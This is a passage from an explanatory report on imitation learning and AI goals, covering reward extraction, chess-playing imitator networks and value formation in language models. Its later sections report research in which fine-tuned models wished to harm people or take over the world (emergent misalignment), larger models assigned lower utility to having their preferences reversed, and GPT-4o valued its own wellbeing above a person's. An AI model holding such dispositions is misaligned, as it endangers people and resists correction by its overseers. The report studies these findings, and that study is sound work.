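The last term is the same for every answer to a given prompt, so the extracted reward ranks answers by how likely the model was to give them.

Two further theorems assume that the training text came from writers who were optimal, in the sense above, for some true reward. Let ε be the model's largest error in the log probability of any token, and H the length of an answer in tokens. The first theorem shows that the model's probability of preferring one answer to another differs from the true probability by at most H · ε/2. With an ε of 0.01 and 200 tokens, this limit is 1, which is no constraint because two probabilities can never differ by more than 1. The second theorem limits how much worse than the writers a model can be. This limit grows with H² · ε for the original model and with H · ε after reinforcement learning on the extracted reward,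 though a smaller limit doesn't prove that the second model is better. Repeating the process brings no gain, because the new policy is already optimal for the reward that produced it.

Li and colleagues then tested whether the reward could pick the better of two answers. On the RM-Bench benchmark, the reward extracted from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was right 70.2% of the time. The best of four purpose-built reward models scored 70.1%, and the best method that prompted the same Qwen model to judge the answers scored 64.6%. The extracted reward did well on safety (91.2%) and chat (84.7%) but was only slightly better than guessing on mathematics (56.7%) and code (53.2%). On the hardest pairs it scored 49.4%.

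These are good results for a method that needs no training of its own, but they only partly support the claim about next-token prediction, because Qwen's developers had already tuned this model to follow instructions and the tested reward differed from the one in the theorems. The tested reward weighted each token 7% less than the one before, down to a floor of 3%, so the opening of an answer counted most.

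Li and colleagues also trained the model Qwen2.5-Math-7B by reinforcement learning, using a reward extracted from the model itself. Its average score on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 33.0 to 38.8, including a rise from 63.0 to 67.4 on MATH-500. But this model improves with almost any reward. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review, reports that random rewards raised its MATH-500 score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards, while models from two other families improved little or got worse. One explanation is that the model had seen the benchmark before. Given the first 60% of each problem, it could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) adds that the official chat format, which Li and colleagues used, lowers the model's starting score, so part of their gain may only make up for that drop.

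### Maximizing what was extracted

Extracting a reward function from an imitator and training an agent to maximize it puts human values back into the agent's objective, along with any errors in the imitator or the extraction.

Suppose a model of Alice recommends the train 90% of the time and a flight 10% of the time. It has 20 equally likely ways to recommend the train and one way to recommend the flight, so each train answer has a probability of 4.5% and the flight answer has 10%. An agent that maximizes the extracted reward will always recommend the flight, even though the model usually recommends the train.

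Length causes a similar error. A log probability is never positive, so each extra token can only lower the total. If a helpful answer has 100 tokens with a probability of 0.8 each, its total probability is about two in ten billion. An empty reply that the model sends once in a million times therefore gets a much higher reward. Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) encountered this bias in *Beyond Imitation* when they trained cloned models on rewards extracted from the clones. With the raw log probability as the reward, a Llama model's answers beat the original clone's in only 49.8% of comparisons on one benchmark and 46.4% on a harder one.

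To stop the reward from favouring short answers, the researchers subtracted the log probability that the clone had assigned halfway through its training, so that the reward measured what the clone had learned since. The Llama model then won 60.6% and 62.5% of the comparisons. The corrected reward could also locate mistakes. In a wage calculation that wrongly multiplied overtime pay by 2.2 instead of 1.2, the wrong digit received a low reward. An extracted reward can thus contain information about what makes an answer good, but somebody had to notice the bias towards short answers and decide that it was wrong.

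Other errors may be harder to notice. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) finds that reward models that score answers by a language model's own probabilities often generalize worse than those with a separate scoring output, because they rely more on superficial features of the wording. *Generalist Reward Models* warns that a model could reward itself for false or harmful answers that fit its learned biases, and suggests occasional corrections from people or fixed rules.

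Even an error-free reward can change behaviour a great deal. Suppose the reward is the log probability and the KL penalty discussed earlier has β = 0.1. An agent that started out flying on 10% of trips would then fly on about one in 31 billion. Alice's occasional flights would disappear, including any she had good reason to take.

### When a reward is also a goal

A spinner that lands on "train" 90% of the time and "flight" 10% yields the same gap of 2.2 units as Alice. The theorem by Cao and colleagues covers every policy that gives each action some probability, whatever produces it. For a policy that always does the same thing, a constant reward is enough, since it makes every action optimal. An imitator that looks up stored responses would therefore yield the same reward as one that plans if both made the same choices, so recovering a reward from a system is no evidence that the system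 pursues anything.

Better evidence comes from testing how well a goal predicts what the system does. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) use the exponential rule to predict an agent's actions from a proposed goal, adjusting how strongly the agent favours better actions to get the best fit. The score is the average log probability of the agent's actions under this prediction, minus their log probability under random choice. Suppose a mouse can go left or right, and it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best prediction has an average log probability of −0.50, compared with −0.69 for random choice, so the score is 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69.

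This measure also becomes trivial if any goal is allowed. An agent that always acts the same way in the same situation gets the highest possible score for the goal of taking exactly those actions. MacDermott and colleagues therefore recommend choosing the variables with care, and note that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards its own text would reveal little. The reward in *Generalist Reward Models* is for exactly that text.

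A goal should also predict behaviour in settings other than those used to infer it. If Alice's train line closes, the spinner still lands on "train" nine times in ten, whereas a goal-directed assistant would change its choice. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that such changes in setting might separate true goals from spurious ones, but their measure covers only the situations an agent encounters.

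The test can miss a goal-directed assistant that fails to find another route only because it can't read the timetable. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) uses subtasks to estimate what each model can do, then measures how much of that ability the model applies to a larger task. Most models did not use their full ability, especially when they had to gather information. The instructions set the goals in these tests, so the results concern how models pursue assigned goals.

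Even a complete record of an agent's behaviour in one environment may not be enough to predict what it will do in another. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) describes a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, knows their effects on its current patients and maximizes the rate of good outcomes. A second drug then fixes every patient's blood pressure. The AI could hold either of two models of the disease that fit all the earlier data. Under one model, the first treatment would now succeed in 20% of cases and the second in 80%. Under the other, the rates would be 80% and 40%. The AI's choice depends on which model it holds, and even an observer who knows its goal can't tell which from its past behaviour.

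Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, combined behavioural tests with an examination of the network. They asked the language model GPT-OSS-20B to reach a goal square in a grid. Rotating or reflecting the grid made no significant difference to its performance, and when a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key and reached the goal every time. But when they removed the door and left the key, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its suboptimal moves were towards the key. When two paths to the goal were equally short and one had a useless key on it, the model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. Its behaviour in the grids with doors could not have shown whether the key was a goal in itself or only a means of opening the door.

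Arghal and colleagues also trained probes, small models that extract information from a network's internal activity. The probes recovered a rough map of the grid, including the positions of the agent and the goal. They also recovered some of the agent's upcoming moves. The agent's actions were broadly consistent with the map. A probe shows that a network contains information, but the network may not use it. To find out whether the agent's moves depend on an internal representation of the goal, researchers would have to alter that representation and see whether the agent heads somewhere else.

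## What networks trained on expert games have learned

Researchers have run tests of this kind on chess networks by altering what a network represents and checking whether its move changes. Board games suit the question because the players plan, online servers record huge numbers of their games, and strong programs can grade every move. Elo ratings measure skill, and a player rated 200 points above an opponent can expect to score about 76%. A rating of 2500 is roughly grandmaster level.

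### Predicting people without search

In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues (2020) adapted the network behind Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, and trained nine versions of it, called Maia, by behavioural cloning. Each version learned from 12 million games between players in one 100-point rating band, with bands from 1100 to 1900. Chess programs usually search through possible continuations before they choose a move, but Maia plays the move to which it assigns the highest probability, without searching.

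Tested on new games by players at these levels, Maia chose the human's move 46% to 53% of the time. Stockfish, a leading search program, did so 33% to 41% of the time, and Leela at most 46%. Each reported Maia network did best with players within about 200 points of its own level. Stockfish predicted players rated 1900 better than players rated 1100 even when limited to looking one move ahead, so weak players evidently differ from strong ones in more than how far ahead they plan.

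McIlroy-Young and colleagues also added a small search to Maia, with ten trial continuations per move. Its accuracy fell by 5 to 10 percentage points.

### Why search hurt in one study and helped in another

Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, added search to the same Maia networks and predicted people better. Both groups used Monte Carlo tree search, which repeatedly follows one line of play into the future. At each position along the way, it tries the move a with the highest value of

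Q(a) + c · τ(a) · √N / (n(a) + 1)

Here Q(a) is the predicted result of the move, τ(a) is the probability that the imitator gives it, n(a) is the number of times the search has tried it, N is the total number of tries, and c is a constant the designers choose. Suppose the search has tried a popular move with τ = 0.6 and Q = 0.50 20 times, and a rare move with τ = 0.1 and Q = 0.55 5 times. With c = 5, the popular move scores 1.21 and the rare one 0.97, so the search tries the popular move again. With c = 0.5, the scores are 0.57 and 0.59, so it tries the rare one. A large c therefore keeps the search close to the imitator, much as a KL penalty does.

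The table gives the percentage of human moves that Jacob and colleagues predicted correctly, with 50 tries per move.

| Players | No search | Best setting of c | c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, rated 1100 | 51.1 | 51.3 | 47.4 |
| Chess, rated 1500 | 52.4 | 52.9 | 50.1 |
| Chess, rated 1900 | 53.2 | 54.3 | 52.4 |
| Go, professionals | 57.8 | 58.5 | 57.1 |

Jacob and colleagues attribute the conflict to the earlier study's settings, which were those of a standard engine designed to win. The last column of their table supports this, since loosely constrained search lowered accuracy in every row. The gain from well-constrained search is small but grows with the players' skill, as one would expect if stronger players plan more deeply.

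Search also made the imitators much stronger. In both games, the network with some search settings won more than 85% of games against the same network without search, and it also predicted people's moves better. In Diplomacy, a seven-player game in which everyone moves at once, a search constrained to stay close to the imitator predicted people's moves about as well as the imitator and scored 1.4 times as much. Without that constraint, search scored well but predicted people's moves poorly.

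Allie, a later model, searches longer in positions where it predicts a human would think longer. Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024), in *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, trained it on 91 million fast games to predict each move, the player's thinking time, and the winner. It predicted 55.7% of moves correctly without search and 55.9% with it, and search improved accuracy only for players rated about 2300 or higher.

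Better networks have since improved accuracy more than search did. On Allie's test games, the version of Maia described in *Chessformer* (2026) reached 57.1% without search. *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess* (2026) reports a network that beats this one by 1.34 points, and by 4.92 points when players are nearly out of time. Most of the larger gain disappeared when the researchers scrambled the clock information, so that information improved prediction more than search did. Search is still useful for modeling strong players, and *Matilda* (2026) combines it with Maia's predictions to model how strong players and particular individuals depart from those predictions.

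Most human moves can be predicted without an explicit search, but the percentage of matching moves does not show how much weaker a network plays without one. In games against people rated about 2500, Allie performed at a level of 2136 without search, 2318 with a fixed amount of search and 2528 with an adjustable amount. Without search, it scored 11.1% against players rated above 2400. A network can agree with experts on most moves and still lose to them, because one blunder can decide a game.

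Cloning experts' moves therefore did not fully reproduce the planning behind them. Allie's designers made up the difference with a search they wrote themselves, rather than one learned by imitation. It looks for moves with a high predicted chance of winning. This is harmless in chess, where everyone knows what the players want. An assistant that improved on its imitation of Alice in this way would need an estimate of what counts as winning for her, which would put her values back into the objective.

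### Looking ahead inside a network

A network without an external search might still have learned to look ahead internally. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, tested this on Leela's policy network, which proposes moves and plays at a rating above 2600 without search. Its developers had trained it to match the results of searches by an earlier version, so it imitates a planner that is a program rather than a person.

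They collected 22,500 puzzles that this network solves and a weaker one does not. In one of them, White gives up a knight, a pawn captures it, and White's rook then delivers checkmate. If the network looks ahead, its choice of the knight move should depend on information about the later rook move. Three kinds of evidence suggest that it does:

- *Replacing activity.* The researchers ran the network on a slightly altered board and copied its internal activity for a single square into a run on the original board. Doing this for the square where the player's second move would land reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to take a probability from 50% to 13%. The most influential of the squares not directly involved averaged 0.55.
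- *Cutting connections.* One component of the network often carries information from the square of the later move back to the square of the first. Setting a single number in it to zero, out of about 1.5 million such numbers, cut the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles.
- *Reading out the plan.* A simple probe could identify the player's second move with 92% accuracy. On a network with random weights, the same kind of probe managed 15%.

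The first two tests are interventions, so they show that the network uses this information rather than merely containing it. But Jenner and colleagues looked at one line of play in each puzzle and did not test whether the network compares alternatives. They also chose difficult positions that the network solves, so the results don't show how often it looks ahead in ordinary play. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) found evidence that Leela considers several possible lines and can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead, and that this behavior varies greatly with the position.

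These findings support the first step of Krueger's argument, that imitating a planner may teach a learner to plan. They are less informative about imitators of people, because Leela copied a systematic search. Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, studied the newest Maia network, which learned from human games and takes the player's rating as an input. Litman removed its attention heads, the parts that pass information between squares, one at a time. As the rating rose from 700 to 2500, the heads that mattered most for a *fork*, a move that attacks two pieces at once, lay on average 0.5 to 0.9 layers deeper in the eight-layer network. If this shift came from looking further ahead, it should be larger in longer puzzles, but it was no larger for checkmates in three moves than for checkmates in one, and it appeared even for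 blunders. The network processes positions differently when it imitates stronger players, but that is not evidence that it plans further ahead.

### When the plan loses to a habit

A network that finds the right plan may still not follow it. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) worked out which move Leela would have played if its processing had stopped at each layer. In 8,648 puzzles, an intermediate layer had the correct move but the final output was wrong. The tests from the earlier study still found look-ahead in these puzzles, and in 97% of them Leela's separate estimate of who is winning favoured the correct move over the one it played.

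The correct move usually began a line that gave up material, and in 68% of cases Leela replaced it with a quiet move. Sandmann and colleagues suspected a general preference for safe moves, which the later layers seemed to apply. To test this, they shifted the network's internal activity so that it gave less weight to the opponent's threats. The network then solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had got wrong. On a broader set of 10,000 puzzles, its success rate rose from 88.6% to 92.4%, although it failed some it had solved before.

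When Sandmann and colleagues ran the kind of search that Leela learns to imitate, it put 93.1% of its weight on the correct move, so the training objective was not at fault. Leela copied the search imperfectly, and in these positions the error made it more cautious than its demonstrator, whereas Krueger worried about copies that plan with fewer limits. The result also complicates judging an imitator by looking for an inner planner, because Leela had a planner that did not determine its move, yet a small change to the network's activity was enough to make it do so.

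### Strong play from predicted evaluations

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tested how well a network could play chess by learning the results of a search without running one itself. They took positions from 10 million human games and had Stockfish estimate the chance of winning after every legal move, spending a twentieth of a second on each. They then trained a transformer with 270 million parameters to predict the resulting 15.3 billion estimates. To play, it makes the move with the highest prediction.

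The network reached a rating of 2895 against people on the website Lichess but only 2299 against other programs, compared with 2713 for Stockfish at the time limit used in training. It solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles, while Stockfish solved 99.8%. Memorization can't explain the network's puzzle score, because only 1.33% of the puzzle positions occurred in the training data.

This player maximizes a predicted score, so it is not an ordinary imitator. Ruoss and colleagues also trained smaller networks for comparison. One that learned to copy Stockfish's moves solved 65.7% of puzzles, while one that learned its evaluations solved 83.3%. The researchers attribute most of the gap to the amount of data, because each position provides only one best move to copy but about 30 moves to evaluate. A record of Alice's bookings is limited in the same way, since it shows which trip she took but not how much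 worse she thought the others were.

Ruoss and colleagues tested how well the network played, not how it chose its moves. Adding layers improved its play up to about 16 layers, which is consistent with a calculation carried out in stages but doesn't establish one. The network plays very strongly even though nothing holds it to a plan from one move to the next. In a completely won position, however, many moves receive nearly the same top score, and the network can switch from one winning plan to another until it draws or even loses. The researchers had to let Stockfish choose among the top moves in such positions.

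### When the pupil beats its teachers

A network trained to imitate weak players can become stronger than they are. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained three transformers on written records of games, each with a different cap on the players' ratings. The networks learned only to predict the next character of the record and were not given the ratings. The networks trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached about 1500, but the one trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass those players.

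The improvement depended on the *temperature*, a setting that controls how strongly a network favours its most likely moves. At a temperature of 1, the network draws moves with the probabilities it has learned. Near zero, it almost always plays the most likely move. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues prove that, in their model, a perfect imitator at temperature 1 cannot beat its best demonstrator, because it behaves like a demonstrator picked at random for each move and its average result therefore equals the average of the demonstrators' results.

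Lowering an imitator's temperature removes mistakes that vary between players but reinforces the ones they share, because choosing the most likely move works like a majority vote. Suppose three players each find the right move 60% of the time and otherwise each make a different mistake. A perfect imitator of the group gives the right move a probability of 60% and each mistake about 13%. It plays the right move 60% of the time at temperature 1, and almost always at a temperature near zero. But if all three players make the same mistake 60% of the time, the imitator almost always makes that mistake at a temperature near zero.

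Lowering the temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points per move, with much larger gains in a few positions. The network trained on the weakest players chose Stockfish's preferred move 29.6% of the time, up from 22.6%. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues suspect that the third network failed to improve because players rated up to 1500 make less varied mistakes, and the moves in its training games were less varied. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call this kind of improvement skill denoising and distinguish it from two other ways a model can outperform its sources, skill selection and skill generalization.

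A network at low temperature no longer imitates its demonstrators faithfully. If the most likely move always has a probability of 60%, playing it every time departs from the demonstrators by 0.51 nats per move, or 19 nats over a game of 38 moves. Each of these moves is ordinary, but at temperature 1 the network would play a whole game of them without a slip only about once in 270 million games.

### No drift towards perfect play

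These networks, trained on games between weak players, outperformed those players only at a low temperature, and the improvement stopped at about 1500, which is ordinary for a club player. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues point out that removing errors doesn't show that a network has found new strategies. Krueger suggested that a learner might find superhuman planning simpler than human planning, but if that were true of these networks, they should have played almost perfectly even at temperature 1. Maia's accuracy also peaked near the level of the players it had copied.

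Jacob and colleagues note that the weakest Maia networks seem to outplay their demonstrators at low temperature. Those networks averaged away the slips of weak players. They also note that the 1900 network falls well short of players rated 1900 in all but the fastest games. It failed to reproduce the calculation that strong players do.

These results count against a general drift towards optimal play, but only for networks of this kind. A network that has to choose a move in one pass through a few layers may be unable to carry out a superhuman search, even if the instructions for that search are simple. The results also cover only finished networks, so they do not show whether a learner plans without human limits for a while during training.

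An imitator that plays badly may also represent more about a position than its moves reveal. Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Dumb*, studied Maia-2, a single network that predicts the moves of players at every level, given their ratings. They selected more than a million positions in which it blunders at its weakest setting and plays the best move at stronger ones. At every setting, simple probes could read 172 chess concepts, such as threats to particular pieces, from its internal activity with about 96% accuracy.

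In the weakest band, the network chose the best move in 14.4% of these positions. Jiao and colleagues then retrained only its final layer, which turns internal activity into a choice of move and holds 8.2% of the network's parameters. The retrained network chose the best move in 82.8% of positions that were not used in the retraining. Maia-2's earlier layers therefore already contained the information needed to choose a better move, even when its output imitated a beginner.

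The retraining taught the weak setting to give answers the network already gave at its strongest setting, so it only uncovered existing skill. A network trained only on beginners' games would probably have less to uncover than Maia-2, which also learned from strong players' games. But an imitator of many people, set to act like one of them, could have hidden abilities that a little further training could bring out.

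### What a chessboard leaves out

Nearly everyone in these games is trying to win, so a network that has winning as its own goal will choose the same moves as one that only predicts what a person trying to win would do. To tell the two apart, researchers would need games from players whose goals vary, such as a parent who plays seriously against friends but lets a child win.

Resignation is the closest thing to such a test in the existing data. Allie resigned in 86.4% of the positions where the human resigned and in 0.1% of those where the human played on. A player that cared only about winning would have no reason to resign while its opponent could still blunder. These results fit an imitator that stops when people stop, but resignations appear in the training games like any other move, so the network could also have learned them as a habit.

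Chess is also a closed environment, where the rules fix what each move does and no legal move earns money, copies the network or changes how its developers will train it next. Instrumental goals can appear only as things like protecting the king or winning material, so the absence of more worrying ones is no evidence that an assistant that can send emails and make payments would lack them too.

Finally, chess has an outside standard, so researchers can use Stockfish to confirm that the moves a low-temperature imitator leaves out are mostly mistakes. If an assistant always booked Alice's most likely trip, it would stop repeating her careless bookings, but it would also stop booking visits to her sick sister, and no program could determine which of the omitted trips were mistakes.

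## What language models take over from the people they imitate

The people whose writing trains a language model have many different goals, unlike the players in a chess archive, who nearly all want to win. They argue, flatter, joke and lie to get what they want. The first stage of training, *pre-training*, teaches the model to predict the next token of their writing. This is behavioural cloning with millions of demonstrators, and it is the largest imitation experiment anyone has run.

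The leading language models of 2026 are trained with a great deal of reinforcement learning as well as imitation, so their behaviour can't show what imitation alone produces. Better evidence comes from *base models*, which have had only pre-training, and from models that researchers then *fine-tuned*, or trained further, on examples alone. However, researchers often start fine-tuning from a finished chatbot, which may already have had reinforcement learning.

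### How much of a chatbot is still an imitator?

Byrnes argued that imitators can't keep learning as people do. He wrote about language models in general, and a reader asked why he discussed them as if imitation were their only training. Byrnes admitted that he had mixed several beliefs together. One is that most of what these models can do comes from imitation, but he doesn't hold it very firmly and didn't say how much he meant by "most". His argument about continual learning doesn't depend on that belief.

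In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), who work at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, review evidence on whether later training mostly brings out abilities a language model already has or teaches it new ones. Guo and colleagues (2025) found that models struggle to learn encryption schemes that are rare in pre-training text, which suggests that later training mostly brings out existing abilities. But Donoway and colleagues (2025) found that small models fine-tuned on hard chess puzzles seemed to learn the skill from scratch. Most of the patterns inside a network that researchers can link to a concept survive later training, and in one comparison fewer than 1% were new. But the new ones often concern behaviors such as refusing a request, so a small change inside a network may matter a great deal to users.

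### Choices that fit a ranking

If models pick up values from the people they imitate, their choices should show some consistency. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested this on 23 language models. They wrote short descriptions of 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and asked the models which of two they would prefer. They presented each pair in both orders, so that a habit of answering "A" would cancel out.

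They then looked for a set of utilities that would reproduce the answers. Each outcome x gets an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and the predicted chance of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages differ by 1 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x 84% of the time. The better such a formula fits, the more the answers resemble those of someone with a stable ranking.

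The fit improved with model size. A *cycle* occurs when a model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. Choosing by coin toss would produce cycles in 25% of triples, but the largest models produced them in fewer than 1%. Mazeika and colleagues also asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

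GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Larger models also assigned lower utility to futures in which their strongest preferences had been reversed, although Mazeika and colleagues say this doesn't show that current models resist such changes.

We can't tell from consistency alone whether a model has values of its own, because a predictor that always answered as one imagined person would could produce just as few preference cycles. Consistency also depends on the question. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked models for numbers, such as how much a given person would pay for an item, and found that no single utility function could reproduce the answers. The models were judging someone else's preferences,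 as an assistant booking trips for Alice would have to do.

### Do the rankings move anything?

In this report's terms, a ranking is part of value-laden cognition only if it drives what the system does. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether it does. They first repeated the forced choices with seven models and obtained rankings that predicted 94.4% of the choices not used to fit them. Then they asked the same models to write essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations as competition entries. If an entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low. Three AI judges, who didn't see the promised outcomes, compared entries written for high-ranked outcomes with entries written for low-ranked ones.

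Across 8,400 pairs, the promise of a preferred outcome made no measurable difference. Other changes to the instructions did.

| Entry compared | Alternative | How often the first entry won |
|---|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome promised | Low-ranked outcome promised | 51.2% |
| Model urged to do its best | No such urging | 76.8% |
| Model told it is "world-class" | Model told it is "skilled" | 61.2% |
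| Harmful outcome promised | No outcome promised | 40.5% |

The second row shows that the models could do better work and that the judges could recognize it. The last row complicates the conclusion, because the models wrote worse entries when winning would fund something harmful, so the prize's purpose evidently had some effect. Zhou and Ackerman chose these harmful causes because developers had probably trained models to oppose them. The one value that did affect the work may therefore owe more to that later training than to imitation.

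Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, made 20 models do the tasks they chose. In one test, models chose between working on a certain number of items and working on twice as many. They chose the shorter version more often for tedious work, such as alphabetizing, than for creative work, such as inventing metaphors, and the gap was wider for more capable models. In another test, models avoided questions whose honest answer the asker wouldn't want to hear. The effect was 310 Elo points, which corresponds to choosing such a question over an otherwise similar one about 14% of the time.

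Wang and colleagues argue that training objectives don't easily explain many of these preferences, since developers often reward models for doing tedious work. Imitation is an obvious possible explanation, because people often complain in writing about tedium. But the experiment tested finished assistants, so it can't separate the influence of imitation from that of the training objectives.

Their strongest result may have a less interesting explanation. They let models write freely, then composed 20 questions that would elicit similar text. Nearly every model preferred these "leisure" questions to all kinds of real questions from Quora, often by hundreds of Elo points. A system that simply favoured whatever led to the text it was already most likely to produce would make the same choice.

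### What is there before reinforcement learning?

Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models have similar rankings, and they suspect that overlapping pre-training text is the reason. This hypothesis is hard to test on base models. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026), the base model Qwen3-8B chose the same answer option on 95% to 100% of the questions, so its answers reveal little about its preferences.

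*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian et al., 2026) used word lists from psychology to compare ten reward models, which developers build by further training an existing language model on human ratings. Those built on Meta's Llama models favoured words related to "agency" (roughly achievement and competence), while those built on Google's Gemma models favoured words related to "communion" (roughly warmth and connection). The difference remained when both kinds were trained on the same ratings in the same way, and it was already present in the probabilities that the base models gave to words. Pre-training therefore leaves an evaluative slant strong enough to survive later training, though a slant in word probabilities is still far from being a goal.

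Fine-tuning on examples has a larger effect on what models say about contested questions. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, fine-tuned four base models on two collections of example answers and repeatedly asked them 550 questions about topics such as immigration and abortion. A classifier judged whether each answer supported the topic, opposed it or stayed neutral. After training on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, a small Llama model's probability of answering neutrally about immigration rose by 0.38, reaching about its final level in the first 9% of training. The same model trained on Alpaca, the other collection, became no more neutral, but its probability of supporting immigration rose by 0.15.

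Here imitation passed on expressed values without reinforcement learning, but the demonstrator was often a machine. Bhatia and colleagues trace the neutrality to GPT-3.5, the chatbot in the recorded conversations, which tended to decline to take sides. A model that copied those conversations learned a behavior that another developer had already trained into GPT-3.5.

Bhatia and colleagues then trained the models further on people's preferences between answers and found that this rarely changed the stances much. In one set of results, covering three topics and three training methods, most probabilities changed by 0.1 or less, though one changed by 0.27. They attribute this to standard datasets, in which the preferred and rejected answers usually express the same values. When they trained the models on a dataset they had built so that the two answers expressed different values, the stances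 did change.

Marks and colleagues compared a finished assistant, Claude Sonnet 4.5, with its base model. They wrote a message in which a user offers two tasks, one that Sonnet 4.5 usually chooses and one that it usually avoids, and says that a coin flip will decide between them. The message stops just before the result, and each model had to continue it. In one version, heads meant a question about dice and tails meant a program for poisoning a city's water. Sonnet 4.5 continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 variants, it favoured the result that led to its preferred task, while the base model typically gave each result about 50% of the time.

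Pre-training therefore did not produce this preference. This is unsurprising, since a base model imitates everyone and has no settled character whose wishes could bias the coin flip. The preference came from later training, which for Claude involves more than imitating examples, so the test can't show whether imitating a single character would have been enough to produce it.

### A narrow lesson can change the whole character

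Imitation is harder to control because a model can learn more than its examples demonstrate. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write code with security holes that the user hadn't asked for. The models then expressed a wish to harm people or take over the world in conversations unrelated to code. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*. Marks and colleagues describe a model that was fine-tuned to use archaic names for birds and then stated that the United States has 38 states, as it did in the late nineteenth century.

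Marks and colleagues explain these results with the persona selection model. During pre-training, a network learns to simulate many characters, or *personas*, because predicting a speech or an argument requires some model of the person speaking. Later training refines one of them, the Assistant. Each training example is evidence about who the Assistant is, and the network shifts towards characters who would have given the answer in that example.

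A small calculation shows how quickly this could happen. Suppose a model treats the Assistant as honest and competent with probability 98%, malicious with 1% and careless with 1%. Suppose also that these three characters would slip a security hole into an ordinary program with probabilities 0.01, 0.3 and 0.2. After two examples of such code, Bayes' rule gives

honest : malicious : careless = 0.98 · 0.01² : 0.01 · 0.3² : 0.01 · 0.2²

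or about 7%, 64% and 29%. The malicious character brings its other habits along, including what it says about humanity.

The explanation predicts that training on insecure code won't make the model broadly misaligned if the user in the examples explicitly asks for such code, perhaps for a lesson on security. All three characters would supply the code in that case, so the examples give no evidence about which of them the Assistant is, and the probabilities don't change. Researchers confirmed this prediction by training on the same code with the instructions changed in this way, a method known as *inoculation prompting*.

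Evidence also comes from inside the networks. Miles Wang and colleagues found a pattern of activity in GPT-4o that became stronger in its misaligned versions. The same pattern responds to quotations from morally dubious characters in ordinary text. Misaligned behaviour increased when the researchers strengthened the pattern and decreased when they suppressed it. The studies of grid-walking agents lacked this kind of intervention. The results suggest that fine-tuning brought out a character the network could already simulate.

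Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) confirm in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that the character does broad damage, but more on some questions than on others. They could partly predict which answers would go wrong from the network's activity on those questions before the narrow fine-tuning, even in the base model. They also tried different training schedules, but had little success in finding a solution that learned the narrow task equally well and did less harm elsewhere.

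The fine-tuning in these experiments was imitation, but models such as GPT-4o had already been trained with reinforcement learning. The experiments show what imitating a few thousand bad examples can do to a trained assistant. They are weaker evidence about a system that has imitated one decent person from the start, though an imitator of Alice that was also trained on the rest of the internet would have learned many other characters it could imitate instead.

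### Traits that travel in lists of numbers

Emergent misalignment at least involves examples that a careful reader would recognize as bad. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a trait can pass between models through data that seem to have nothing to do with it, which they called *subliminal learning*. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) summarizes the set-up:

1. Researchers instruct a teacher model to have some trait, for example an obsession with cats.
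2. The teacher continues sequences of numbers, such as 845, 778, 982, without mentioning cats.
3. A student model is fine-tuned to predict the teacher's numbers.
4. Researchers ask the student about other things, such as its favourite animal.

The student sometimes answers "cat", and may add a pun about purring. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and also found it in a small Qwen model. Others have found it in a small Gemma model.

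Cloud and colleagues did not find this effect when the teacher and the student came from different base models. A simplified example shows why a shared base model could matter. Suppose the instruction to love cats raises some quantity inside the teacher by 1, which slightly changes the numbers it chooses and greatly changes how it talks about cats. A student with the same base model can match the altered numbers by raising the same quantity by 1, which also changes how it talks about cats. In a student with a different base model, the internal change that reproduces the numbers probably has nothing to do with cats.

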